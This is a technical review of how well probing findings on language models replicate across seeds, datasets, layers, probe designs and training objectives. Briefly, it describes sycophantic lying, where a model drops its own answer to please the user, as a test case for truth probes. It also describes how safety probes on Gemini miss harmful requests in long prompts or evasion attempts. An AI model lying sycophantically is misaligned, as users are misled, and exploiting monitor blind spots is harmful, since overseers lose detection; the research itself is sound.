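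A third measure compares checkpoints of the same run rather than different seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues calculated the angle between the subspaces that the probes use at one checkpoint and the next, where 0° means the same subspace and 90° means perpendicular ones. The angle fell to about 20° by the end of training, so each run was stabilising, but this doesn't show how far apart two seeds ended up.

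Runs agreed less on individual answers than on overall scores. On multiple-choice questions, van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of seed 0 using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance agreement. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. For questions with four options and evenly spread answers, two runs with this κ would choose the same option 62.5 percent of the time. The runs still had similar accuracy because they got different questions right.

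### Two runs that went wrong

Van der Wal and colleagues identified seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters as outliers because their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. Both runs also had spikes in training loss.

To find out what had happened to the weights, they calculated 14 statistics of the weights at every checkpoint and fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorted the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs went through the states in order. The two outliers entered the third state too early, skipped the fourth, and later fell back to states they had already left. When they fell back, accuracy dropped sharply, as did the variance of the singular values, which describe how strongly a weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

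The weights of the two runs diverged from the usual training trajectory long before their accuracy fell. But this gives little early warning, because van der Wal and colleagues could reliably predict a run's final accuracy only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Two failures in ten runs are consistent with a true failure rate between 3 and 56 percent. None of the 40 runs of smaller models met the criterion for an outlier, which may mean that larger models are less stable, though two cases are weak evidence for a trend. One of the five medium-sized models in an older GPT-2 set also has a known fault, so *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) leaves it out.

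Leaving such runs out is reasonable, but the conclusion then applies only to runs of the procedure that trained normally. A researcher needs the loss curve, or several seeds, to know whether a given checkpoint came from one. Van der Wal and colleagues identified their outliers from accuracy, loss and weights, so it is unclear how much using one of them would have harmed a probing study's conclusions.

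### When and where attention heads form

Location is the part of the question that a probe on mixed layers cannot answer. Trott used the same Pythia models to study it. Trott's five respects in which a component can recur in another model are function, development (when it appears in training), position (its absolute or relative depth), relation (how it connects to other components) and configuration (its region of the space of weights or activations). A finding can carry over in one respect and fail in another. Trott tested this on previous-token heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that sets, for each token, how much information to take from each token before it. Previous-token heads take most of it from the token immediately before. For a sentence of n tokens, Trott scored each head h by

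R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

where A_h(i, j) is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. A head that attended only to the previous token would score 1.

Trott calculated this on English stories for nine seeds each of the 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameter models. At every size, the best head's score started to climb at around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. The curves correlated at 0.99 on average between two seeds of the same size, and at 0.95 between two models of different sizes. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 but none in between, so the timing agrees to within roughly a factor of two.

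The position of previous-token heads was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has six layers, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Models of all sizes showed some sign of a peak in the middle layers. The timing results held when Trott measured attention to the previous token in another way, but the positional results did not.

Swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect head 2 to do the same thing in every seed. The layers of a trained model cannot be swapped this way, so the variation between layers 3 and 4 is informative. It refutes the specific claim about layer 3 but is compatible with the looser claim about layers near the middle. Trott's scores describe where heads attend and do not establish what the heads contribute to the model's predictions.

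Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied attention heads that help with ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured the cosine distance between a model's vectors for the ambiguous word in pairs of sentences, and checked how well these distances predicted people's judgements of how related the two meanings were. They also looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word before it that settles its meaning.

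In the standard 14-million-parameter Pythia, two such heads were in layer 3. When Rivière and Trott disabled them by zeroing the weights that direct their attention, the model's vectors predicted human judgements less well. Predictions worsened more than when they disabled two other heads in the same layer, so these heads contribute to separating the meanings, at least in that model.

They then repeated the search in nine more seeds, but did not disable any heads. The models improved at similar points in training, and attention to the disambiguating word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in all of them. But the head with the strongest attention to that word was in layer 3 in roughly half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. A researcher who chose to disable heads in layer 3 based on the standard model would have picked the wrong layer in about half of the others.

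This is weaker support for Trott's result than it appears. Both studies used the same nine small models. In the sentences about ambiguous words, the disambiguating word always comes right before the ambiguous one, so a plain previous-token head would attend to it too. When Rivière and Trott inserted words to make phrases like "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads in the standard model attended mainly to "of". The two studies may therefore have observed some of the same heads changing layers.

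Rivière and Trott describe the seeds as differing only in their initial weights, but the PolyPythias seeds also changed the order and packing of the text, so either difference could have caused the change of layer. The release includes six extra runs at 160 million parameters that could help separate the two possible causes, since three change only the data order and three change only the initial weights.

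### Why some findings replicate better than others

One explanation for these results is that whether a property is decodable overall stays the same across seeds, while small effects vary in size, sign and exact location. Part of this follows from arithmetic. If an effect is normally distributed across seeds with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of runs in which it is negative is Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If a probe beats its baseline by 30 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, practically no run will reverse that result. An association with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 will reverse in 31 percent of runs, and two randomly chosen runs will have opposite signs 43 percent of the time.

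Probes can also adjust to differences between seeds that change the result of an association test. Suppose a second model's activations are h′ = Mh, where M is an invertible matrix. If a linear probe with weights A works on h, one with weights AM⁻¹ gives exactly the same predictions on h′, and training can find it. But the cosines used in SEAT can change greatly if, for example, M stretches one dimension tenfold. In practice, probes can only partly compensate for a change of seed, because the models do not differ by an exact linear map and description-length probes penalise large weights. This is still a reason to expect SEAT to vary more than probe accuracy, even when two models contain the same information.

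Aribandi and colleagues offer a related explanation, which is that BERT is trained to assign the right likelihoods to words, and many arrangements of sentence vectors would do this equally well. They also found that sentences about the concepts in SEAT often failed to form separate clusters, and that the clustering changed during training and from run to run. If the groups overlap, the direction from one to the other will be unreliable. The same reasoning may apply to where in the model information is found, since the model needs the right information when it makes its prediction, but whether layer 3 or layer 4 supplied it makes little difference to the training objective.

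Comparisons within a set of models test this explanation better than comparing BERT's SEAT results with Pythia's probe scores, because those two studies differ in model, training data and test as well as in the kind of claim. In the MultiBERTs, gender bias varied far more between seeds than coreference accuracy did, although both came from the same classifiers on the same activations. Van der Wal and colleagues likewise found that gender bias varied widely among models with similar accuracy. They suspected that the bias benchmarks caused this, since these can be small and contain poor items.

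Noise from a finite test set can account for much of the apparent variation between seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tunings of BERT-base on MRPC, a small dataset. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was only 0.21, so most of the apparent difference came from the choice of test items. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the spread reflected real differences between the models. A researcher who finds that small effects vary between seeds needs to rule out test-set noise before concluding that the models differ.

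*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) offers looser support from four seeds of one model. It maps how the model's internal organisation develops. The large-scale layout recurred in all four seeds, though some details differed. The main analysis focuses on the first seed.

Effect size can't be the whole explanation, though, because some very large effects also fail to replicate. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same BERT-base checkpoint 100 times on MultiNLI, changing only the initial weights of the output classifier and the order of the examples. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent, and pairs of models gave the same label to an average of 93.1 percent of the items.

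They also tested the models on HANS, where word overlap can be misleading. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, although the words are the same. On items like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. The study measures behaviour after fine-tuning and uses no probe, but it is a clear case of underspecification. Relying on word overlap seldom leads to wrong answers on ordinary MultiNLI examples, so a model can do well on them with or without that shortcut.

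McCoy's better and worse models seem to be distinct solutions. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that they lie in separate basins, regions of low training loss with a barrier of higher loss between them. All 100 models started from the same pretrained checkpoint, so probing that checkpoint could not have predicted which would fail.

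A better version of the explanation may be that a finding replicates when the training objective strongly favours it and the effect is large compared with both the seed variation and the noise of the test. Part of speech meets both conditions because it helps a model predict words and is easy to detect. The timing of previous-token heads also fits this explanation, because attending to the previous token helps prediction at any model size. No study has yet applied an association test, a probe at each layer and a test of overall decodability to the same set of seeds. The ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters would make such a study possible.

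### Models above 410 million parameters

All the results above on probes and attention heads across seeds come from models with at most 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at that size because of the cost. They mention that in 2024 another group trained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 design but never released them. Those models are about 17 times as large as the biggest PolyPythias model.

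Some larger sets are now public. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that DataDecide, a collection of models made for comparing training datasets, includes three seeds at one billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Three seeds can reveal a large instability but provide only weak evidence against one. If a property were decodable in all three, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of runs where it isn't decodable would still be 63 percent, compared with 26 percent if it were decodable in ten out of ten.

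Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, used Pythia, DataDecide and a third family, Delphi, to study how disagreement between seeds changes with model size. They pooled the next-token predictions of several seeds and measured how far each model was from the pool. In these families, disagreement shrank in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ was between about 0.14 and 0.20, so models ten times as large would have 27 to 37 percent less disagreement between seeds. If probe results followed the same trend, their differences between seeds would also shrink only slowly as models grew. However, the study measured predictions, and the location of a property inside the network could behave differently.

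## Holding the model fixed and changing the probing dataset

Researchers cannot detect a fault in a probe's labelled data by retraining the model with new seeds. If the labels correlate with a sentence's topic, length, particular words or template, the probe can learn one of these instead of the property it is meant to detect. This will probably happen on every checkpoint, because any language model's activations contain such simple information. The finding then replicates across seeds even though it is an artefact of the probing dataset. Researchers can detect this by keeping the checkpoint fixed and changing the dataset.

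### A truth probe that detects "not"

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model encodes the truth of statements. They collect 1,000 sentences about cities, half of them true, and make most of the false ones by adding "not" to true ones.

| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| True | 450 ("Paris is in France") | 50 ("Paris is not in Japan") |
| False | 50 ("Paris is in Japan") | 450 ("Paris is not in France") |

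A probe that answers "false" whenever it detects "not" labels 900 of the 1,000 sentences correctly, or 90 percent. On a balanced set, with 250 sentences in each cell, it scores 50 percent. If the cells with 450 sentences and the cells with 50 swap sizes, it scores 10 percent.

The usual safeguards would miss the problem. The presence of "not" is easy to extract from a model's activations, so the description length would be short. The probe would do badly on randomly assigned labels, so its selectivity would be high. More sentences of the same kind would only make the 90 percent estimate more precise.

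The probe's failure on the balanced set shows what this probe learned, but the model may still encode truth. To check, the researchers would have to retrain the probe on balanced data, where the word "not" doesn't predict whether a statement is true.

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports a shortcut in probes of vision-language models. The probe had to find node A in a diagram and identify its colour. It was 100 percent accurate on image patches that contained coloured nodes, because it predicted the colour of the patch without determining whether the patch showed node A. The fix was to add diagrams with no node A to the probe's training data, with "not applicable" as a separate answer.

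### What the wording alone can predict

Researchers can only balance a dataset against shortcuts they have thought of. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses a more general check, which is to train a classifier on a simple description of the input, such as counts of words and letter sequences, without any activations. Its score is the floor. If the best possible score is the ceiling, the share of the available room that a probe gains is

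U = (probe score − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to published probes, including those of Marks and Tegmark (2023), who reported that language models represent truth along a linear direction. On nine of their eleven datasets, the floor was between 45 and 65 percent, so the wording revealed little about whether a statement was true. On the other two, which compare numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than"), it was 99 and 97 percent. Even a high score from a probe trained and tested on either of those is weak evidence that the model represents truth.

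The wording accounted for much more of the result in Chen and colleagues (2024). Their probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, a chat model from Meta, with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. Garg's wording-only classifiers scored 92 to 98 percent, and every probe score was within the margin of error of that floor.

Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with the given attributes, so the text was full of cues to those attributes. When Garg trained the classifiers on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent, so some of the cues were specific to the model that wrote the conversations. Llama-2-Chat may still represent its users' attributes, but these conversations can't show whether it does, because the text already reveals the attributes.

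A low floor is weaker evidence than a high one because word counts cannot capture every shortcut. *Probing the Probes* (2025) instead builds a comparison probe designed to detect features that are correlated with a concept but not necessary for it. It concludes that ordinary linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such features.

### Syntax in nonsense sentences

Anyone who knows what dogs and balls do can guess the subject of "the dog chased the ball" without analysing its grammar. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) tests whether probes for syntax depend on such knowledge of meaning.

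They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary English sentences to recover each sentence's dependency tree, which links grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. They then tested the probes on other sentences in which they had replaced words with invented ones of the same grammatical form, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The trees stayed the same, so a probe that had learned only syntax should have done equally well.

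Scores fell for all three models probed, the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. RoBERTa has BERT's architecture but was trained differently. The share of links that one probe recovered fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. BERT still scored 20.4 points above the best baseline without context on this measure.

The other probe predicts how many links separate two words and is scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell built a baseline that ignores the words and gives every sentence of a given length the same typical tree. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 that comes from linking each word to its neighbour.

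The new test set also widened the gap between the models. BERT was ahead of RoBERTa by 0.004 on ordinary sentences and by 0.020 on nonsense, although neither checkpoint had changed. Anyone claiming that one training recipe leads to better syntax than another would need to specify the test sentences, even before considering seeds.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about what the models encode, because the drop may reflect a weakness of the probes. They wanted to train the probes on nonsense as well, but did not have enough invented words. The models may also process unfamiliar words less well in general, in which case part of the drop would not come from the probes' reliance on meaning.

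### Truth and negation at different depths

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that earlier truth classifiers, trained on statements without negation, failed on negated versions of the same statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that whether truth probes generalise to negated statements depends on the layer.

A little algebra explains how. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A model might encode t along one direction and the product t × p along another. For sentences about cities, t × p is 1 whenever the named city is in the named country, whether or not the sentence contains "not". In affirmative sentences t and t × p are identical, so a probe can use either. If its score is a·t + b·(t × p), then

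- on affirmative statements the score is (a + b)t
- on negated statements the score is (a − b)t

With b greater than a, the probe is right about affirmative statements and reversed on negated ones.

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,116 affirmative sentences about cities. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one, which is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfectly reversed probe. AUROC on affirmative sentences was close to 1 from layer 4 onwards, but on negated sentences it was close to 0 from layers 4 to 10 before recovering. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

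They also measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction accounted for. At layer 7, t × p accounted for about 38 percent and t for about 10 percent. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33 percent, and t dominated in later layers. Bürger and colleagues had proposed these two directions in 2024 after studying layer 12, which now looks transitional. Depending on the layer, someone probing this one checkpoint could report that its truth direction reverses under negation, that truth needs two directions, or that one direction is enough.

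In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and suggested that whether a probe works on negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe. To test this, they trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using Llama models of increasing capability. According to Poulis and colleagues, probes transferred well across simple logical changes like negation, but less well to question-answering benchmarks.

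Larger models do not always do better. Garg reports that when Marks and Tegmark trained on affirmative sentences about cities and tested on negated ones, accuracy was 75 percent for Llama-2-13B and 37 percent for Llama-2-70B. Bao's comparison, like Marks and Tegmark's, uses a chosen layer in each model. Poulis found both reversal and success within a single model, so a difference between two models could partly reflect how far each model's processing had progressed by the chosen layer.

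### Truth across tasks and domains

A probe that relies on a shortcut is less likely to work on a different subject, because cues in the wording seldom carry over. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on both number datasets, "larger than" and "smaller than", and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The probes were 97 percent accurate for both Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. Garg's wording-only classifier, trained and tested the same way, scored 49 percent, so U is (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.94.

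Probes trained on "larger than" alone and tested on "smaller than" scored 7 percent for the 13B model and 55 percent for the 70B model. The wording-only classifier got every answer wrong. If the first number is high, for instance, "x is larger than y" is likely to be true and "x is smaller than y" is likely to be false. Training on both datasets probably helped because it made such cues useless, as a balanced set does with "not".

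Probes can also transfer poorly from easier statements to harder ones. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that listed five cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by the list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on these statements, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", averaged 0.96 on simple statements about cities but did much worse on sums with two or three operations. The harder statements in these datasets were also longer, so the results don't fully separate the effects of difficulty and length.

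The "truth direction" found in a checkpoint depends on the prompt around the statement as well as the layer. When Poulis and colleagues placed "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, they found a truth direction almost at right angles to the one they found without it. Probes trained on two-operation sums transferred only weakly to simple facts without such questions, but transferred with an average AUROC of 0.96 with them.

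*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of statements, which were true by definition, observation or logic, within a work of fiction, or ethically. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any of these types worked well on the others. But such probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, sycophantic lying, the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. In the other, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie because it goes against the request.

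A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain may fail to find it. They also found directions that work in one domain but perform near chance in others, and argue that directions of every degree of generality coexist.

However, joint training cannot establish that the domains share anything. Suppose truth lies along a direction u₁ in one domain and a perpendicular direction u₂ in another, and that statements in each domain do not vary along the other's direction. A probe with weights u₁ + u₂ would classify statements perfectly in both domains but perform at chance in a third domain with its own direction u₃. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the general directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones.

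Leaving a whole domain out of training would test whether domains share a truth direction. Junteng Liu and colleagues came closer to this test in their 2024 work on what they called a universal truthfulness hyperplane. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 percent of their accuracy on others, while training on more than 40 varied datasets led to robust transfer across tasks. This is better evidence for a shared direction than joint training on the test domains. It doesn't establish how far the direction extends, and Ying and colleagues' results on lying suggest that covering ordinary truth in training doesn't guarantee transfer to lying.

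Ying and colleagues could explain differences in transfer almost perfectly from the directions themselves. They compared a probe w_A from the training domain with a probe w_B from the test domain using

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This accounted for 98 percent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The formula is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe that agrees with one already known to work in that domain will naturally work there too, and researchers need labels from the new domain to train w_B. The measure therefore explains transfer well but cannot forecast it for a domain without labels.

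### Three explanations for failed transfer

When a probe fails on a new dataset, at least three things could have gone wrong, and each has different implications for the model.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe learned a shortcut | Balance the data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label | The old probe fails and a retrained one succeeds |
| The model encodes the property differently by context | Train a probe in each context, on balanced data with one definition of the label | Each probe works in its own context but not in the others |
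| The label means different things in the two datasets | Relabel both datasets by one definition | Transfer improves although the activations are the same |

The encoding in Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello, clearly depends on context. A linear probe classified squares as black, white or empty with about 74 percent accuracy. Garg could reach 80 percent using only a record of who had placed each disc, ignoring the flips that change a disc's colour. But a linear probe reached 99 percent when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move.

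Both labellings describe the same board, but whether "mine" means black depends on whose turn it is, so the direction for black reverses with every change of turn. When black is about to move, the two sets of labels match, so a linear probe restricted to those positions should find colour as easily as ownership. The low score therefore reflects a mismatch between the researchers' label and how the model organises the board.

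The early-layer results on negation have the same structure, which makes them harder to classify. The probe may have learned a shortcut, namely whether the city and country match, or the layer may encode truth with a sign that depends on negation. Training one linear probe on affirmative and negated sentences together would help to decide between these descriptions. If that probe succeeds, the layer also has a direction for truth itself. If only separate probes for each kind of sentence succeed, the second description fits better.

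A probe trained on the pretence data of Ying and colleagues had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Much of this failure is due to their label, which counts true statements as lies. Relabelling the pretence data by literal truth would reverse the probe and raise its AUROC to about 0.72 (one minus 0.28). In the other direction, probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55 on the pretence data, which is close to chance under either definition, so the model probably also encodes truth differently when it is pretending.

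Some disagreements about truth probes may likewise arise partly because the studies used different labels. Orgad and colleagues (2025) probed for errors in a model's own answers, while Marks and Tegmark probed for the truth of statements supplied to the model. Ying and colleagues cite the poor transfer between tasks that Orgad and colleagues found as evidence against a general truth direction, but a model could represent whether a statement is true without representing whether its own answer is right.

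Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, avoided the labelling problem by generating their own images. They drew 10,000 scenes in each of two visual styles, using the same coordinates to place people and animals in both. For DINOv3, a pretrained image model, a probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true positions when it was tested on the style it was trained on, and 0.65 when it was tested on the other. Position means the same in both styles, so the drop must come from style-specific cues or encoding. The correlation of 0.65 shows that part of the encoding is shared.

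They argue more broadly that an accurate linear probe is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a linear representation. A probe can succeed without one because a wide enough network makes almost any smooth property linearly readable, even with random weights. A probe can also fail on a network that represents the property linearly but packs many features into overlapping directions. By "linear representation" they usually mean that the property accounts for most of the variation in the activations. Their results do not challenge the weaker claim that the property is decodable.

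Kutluozen and colleagues also predict that when a representation fails their tests, adding a probe's direction to the activations will steer the model as intended on familiar data, but less well on new combinations of features or shifted data. They have not tested this prediction. If it is right, a probe's accuracy on one dataset will be a poor guide to how well its direction steers the model on other data.

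A score can also fall because the new data contain less information. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then probed for the total precision of the evidence, which depends on a quantity the model has to infer. On a shifted dataset, the probe's R², the share of variance it explains, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling, or highest achievable R², also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. As a fraction of the range between floor and ceiling, the probe's score was 0.78 before the shift and 0.82 after it, so the representation was no worse. Garg could calculate the ceiling because the data were synthetic, but this calculation is rarely possible for language.

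### How many labelled examples a comparison needs

All these diagnoses assume that the difference in scores is real. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked how large a probing dataset has to be to distinguish two models or two probes.

The study measured power, the chance that a test will detect a difference that exists, with a target of at least 80 percent. For comparing how well multilingual BERT and GloVe identify whether a sentence is in the past or present tense, 1,024 test items were too few and 4,096 were enough, with four times as many items for training. Comparing BERT with a copy damaged by training on scrambled text required only 256 test items, because the difference was much larger.

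They also offer a formula for planning. Researchers run a small pilot study, note the difference d between the two accuracies, and collect

n = 8 ln(2|F|/δ)/d²

training examples, where |F| is the number of different probes that could be trained and δ is a small error probability, which they set at 10⁻⁸. For a linear probe on BERT this comes to about 383/d², so halving the difference quadruples the requirement.

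The recommended dataset sizes are unstable because d, the estimated difference, is noisy. For BERT against GloVe, pilots of different sizes gave differences of 0.9 to 4.9 points and recommendations of 158,315 to 4.6 million examples. The paper's simulations suggest that 16,384 examples would have been enough.

The formula also uses the wrong number of possible probe settings. A probe with 769 weights, each of which can take 2³² values, has (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ possible settings, but Zhu and colleagues use 2³² × 769. The correct number would make the requirement about 350 times larger. The formula is therefore better treated as a rule of thumb that held up in their simulations than as a guarantee, and the simulated power is the more useful result.

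More data will not reveal a difference between probes if none exists. When Zhu and colleagues compared a linear probe with a small neural network on detecting swapped words, about 16,400 test items were not enough to distinguish them, and the training set size given by the formula was between 0.8 and 7.8 million examples. They advise repeating the pilot on different subsets to recognise such cases.

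### The probe's own seed and design

Even when the checkpoint and the labelled data are both fixed, the result can depend on the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) developed probes that use the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The test sets all differed from the training data, for example by including long prompts, multi-turn conversations or attempts to evade detection.

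The standard linear probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 0.2, which is above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens it is −0.99, and the probe misses the request. Taking the highest score instead gives 5 in both cases. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe built on this idea did better on long prompts than averaging probes. A researcher who had tried only averaging might have concluded that the model does not encode harmful intent in long prompts, even though the averaging caused the misses.

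Broad generalisation required varied training data as well as better design. Attempts to evade detection remained a problem. Cost limited the choice of data, since training on long prompts would have been more than ten times as expensive.

Results also varied considerably with the probe's random starting weights, particularly for nonlinear probes. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained many probes and kept those that did best on validation data, which also improved test results. This makes sense for a company that wants one good detector, but it can mislead when comparing models, because the best of 100 probes on one model will tend to beat the only probe on another, even if both encode the property equally well. A fair comparison would average over several probe seeds, or select the best from the same number of probes for each model.

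## Training one architecture on different data and objectives

Released models such as BERT and GPT-2 differ in many ways, so comparing them does not show which difference caused a gap in probe scores. Researchers can find out by training the models themselves and changing one factor at a time, which is called matched training. If a probing result changes with the training text or objective while the architecture stays fixed, the result does not depend on the architecture alone.

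### What a matched comparison estimates

Suppose a researcher trains one architecture with objective 1 and again with objective 2, on the same text, and probes both models. With S₁(s) and S₂(s) for the probe scores that seed s leads to, the effect of changing the objective is

Δ = average over seeds of [S₂(s) − S₁(s)]

For Δ to reflect only the objective, the models need the same size, text, tokeniser, batch size, number of training steps and learning-rate schedule. The researcher also has to use the same kind of probe and the same labelled data for both models. With a single run per objective, the measured difference also includes random variation from both training runs.

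Researchers cannot always keep everything else equal. Suppose one model trains on a text of 100 million words and another on a text of a billion. If both process ten billion words in total, the first goes through its text 100 times and the second ten times. If both go through their text ten times, the second gets ten times as many training steps. Either comparison is legitimate, but "the effect of more data" means something different in each. The learning rate poses a similar problem, because a rate that suits one objective may be poor for another. Researchers can use the same rate for every model or tune each model separately with equal effort, and the two choices can give different answers.

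The difference in probing results between two training objectives or datasets depends on what the researcher holds fixed. Changing the objective might affect the results a lot in a 12-layer network and very little in a four-layer one, so a controlled comparison at one size doesn't establish an effect for the architecture in general.

### Twelve training tasks for a recurrent network

In their 2019 paper comparing released models, Liu and colleagues also ran a matched experiment. They trained ELMo's two-layer recurrent design on Penn Treebank text twelve times, each time for a different task. One task was language modelling in both directions, and the other eleven used annotations of the same text, such as parts of speech or the grammatical links between words. They then froze each network, trained linear probes for nine target tasks and averaged the scores.

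The table gives these averages for some of the networks, with probes that read a weighted mixture of the layers.

| Training | Average probe score |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 54.4 |
| Finding the phrases that a word like "and" joins | 56.9 |
| Deciding whether two words have a semantic link | 59.8 |
| Part of speech | 65.1 |
| Detailed grammatical categories (CCG supertags) | 66.1 |
| Naming the grammatical link between two words | 66.1 |
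| Language modelling | 66.5 |
| Language modelling on 800 million tokens of news | 78.9 |

Language modelling had the highest average, but it beat two of the annotated tasks by less than half a point. With one run per task, the order at the top could easily be due to chance. Training the same language model on much more text added 12.4 points, more than the 9.6-point range across the twelve tasks.

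Results differed widely between target tasks, which the averages don't show. Networks were best at naming grammatical links in web text when they had first trained on the same task in the Treebank's newspaper text. Language modelling was worse preparation for this target than that task and several other grammatical tasks, including supertagging and identifying the phrase around a word. No objective was best for linguistic knowledge in general, and networks tended to do well on properties close to what they had trained on.

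The most useful layer also changed with the amount of text:

| Language model trained on | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 66.5 | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| 800 million tokens of news | 64.4 | 79.1 | 77.7 |

Layer 0 builds a vector for each word from its spelling alone. In the model trained on the Treebank, the two layers that use context added nothing to the average score, while in the other model they added more than 13 points. Liu and colleagues conclude from their released models that the first recurrent layer is the most transferable. The same architecture and objective do not produce this pattern when the model is trained on little text, so the claim should be qualified by training data as well as architecture.

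### Five objectives for BERT

BERT's success at filling in masked words makes it tempting to credit that objective with what probes find in BERT. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, tested this by training BERT with five objectives:

- predicting the masked word
- detecting which words someone has shuffled within the text or replaced at random
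- predicting only the first character of the masked word, from 29 classes
- predicting the sum of the masked word's character codes, modulo 5
- predicting a class from 0 to 4 that has been assigned to the masked word at random

They considered the first two linguistically motivated and the other three not. Character codes are the numbers computers use for letters. For "cat" they are 99, 97 and 116, which add up to 312, so the right answer is 2. A person would struggle to see any connection between a sentence and this number.

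All the models used the same 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. At each size, the architecture and the number of steps were also the same for every objective. Alajrami and Aletras then trained a small neural network as a probe at each layer for nine tasks, with 100,000 labelled sentences per task. The probe read the vector that BERT computes for a special token at the start of the sentence. Averaging the best layer's accuracy over the nine tasks gives these scores:

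| Objective | 12 layers | 8 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked word | 76.4 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Shuffled and replaced words | 78.1 | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| First character | 76.4 | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Character-code sum | 76.1 | 73.9 | 72.1 |
| Random class | 67.3 | 72.2 | 71.9 |

The 12-layer model trained to predict the sum of a masked word's character codes had almost the same average probing score as the model trained to predict the word itself. It scored 4.5 points higher on one task, identifying the top-level phrases of a sentence (81.4 against 76.9). The paper's text gives masked-word prediction a score of 83.6 on this task, but the results table lists that score for the model trained on shuffled and replaced words.

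The result is less strange than it first seems. To predict the class of a hidden word, a network has to estimate

P(class k | context) = sum of P(w | context) over all words w in class k

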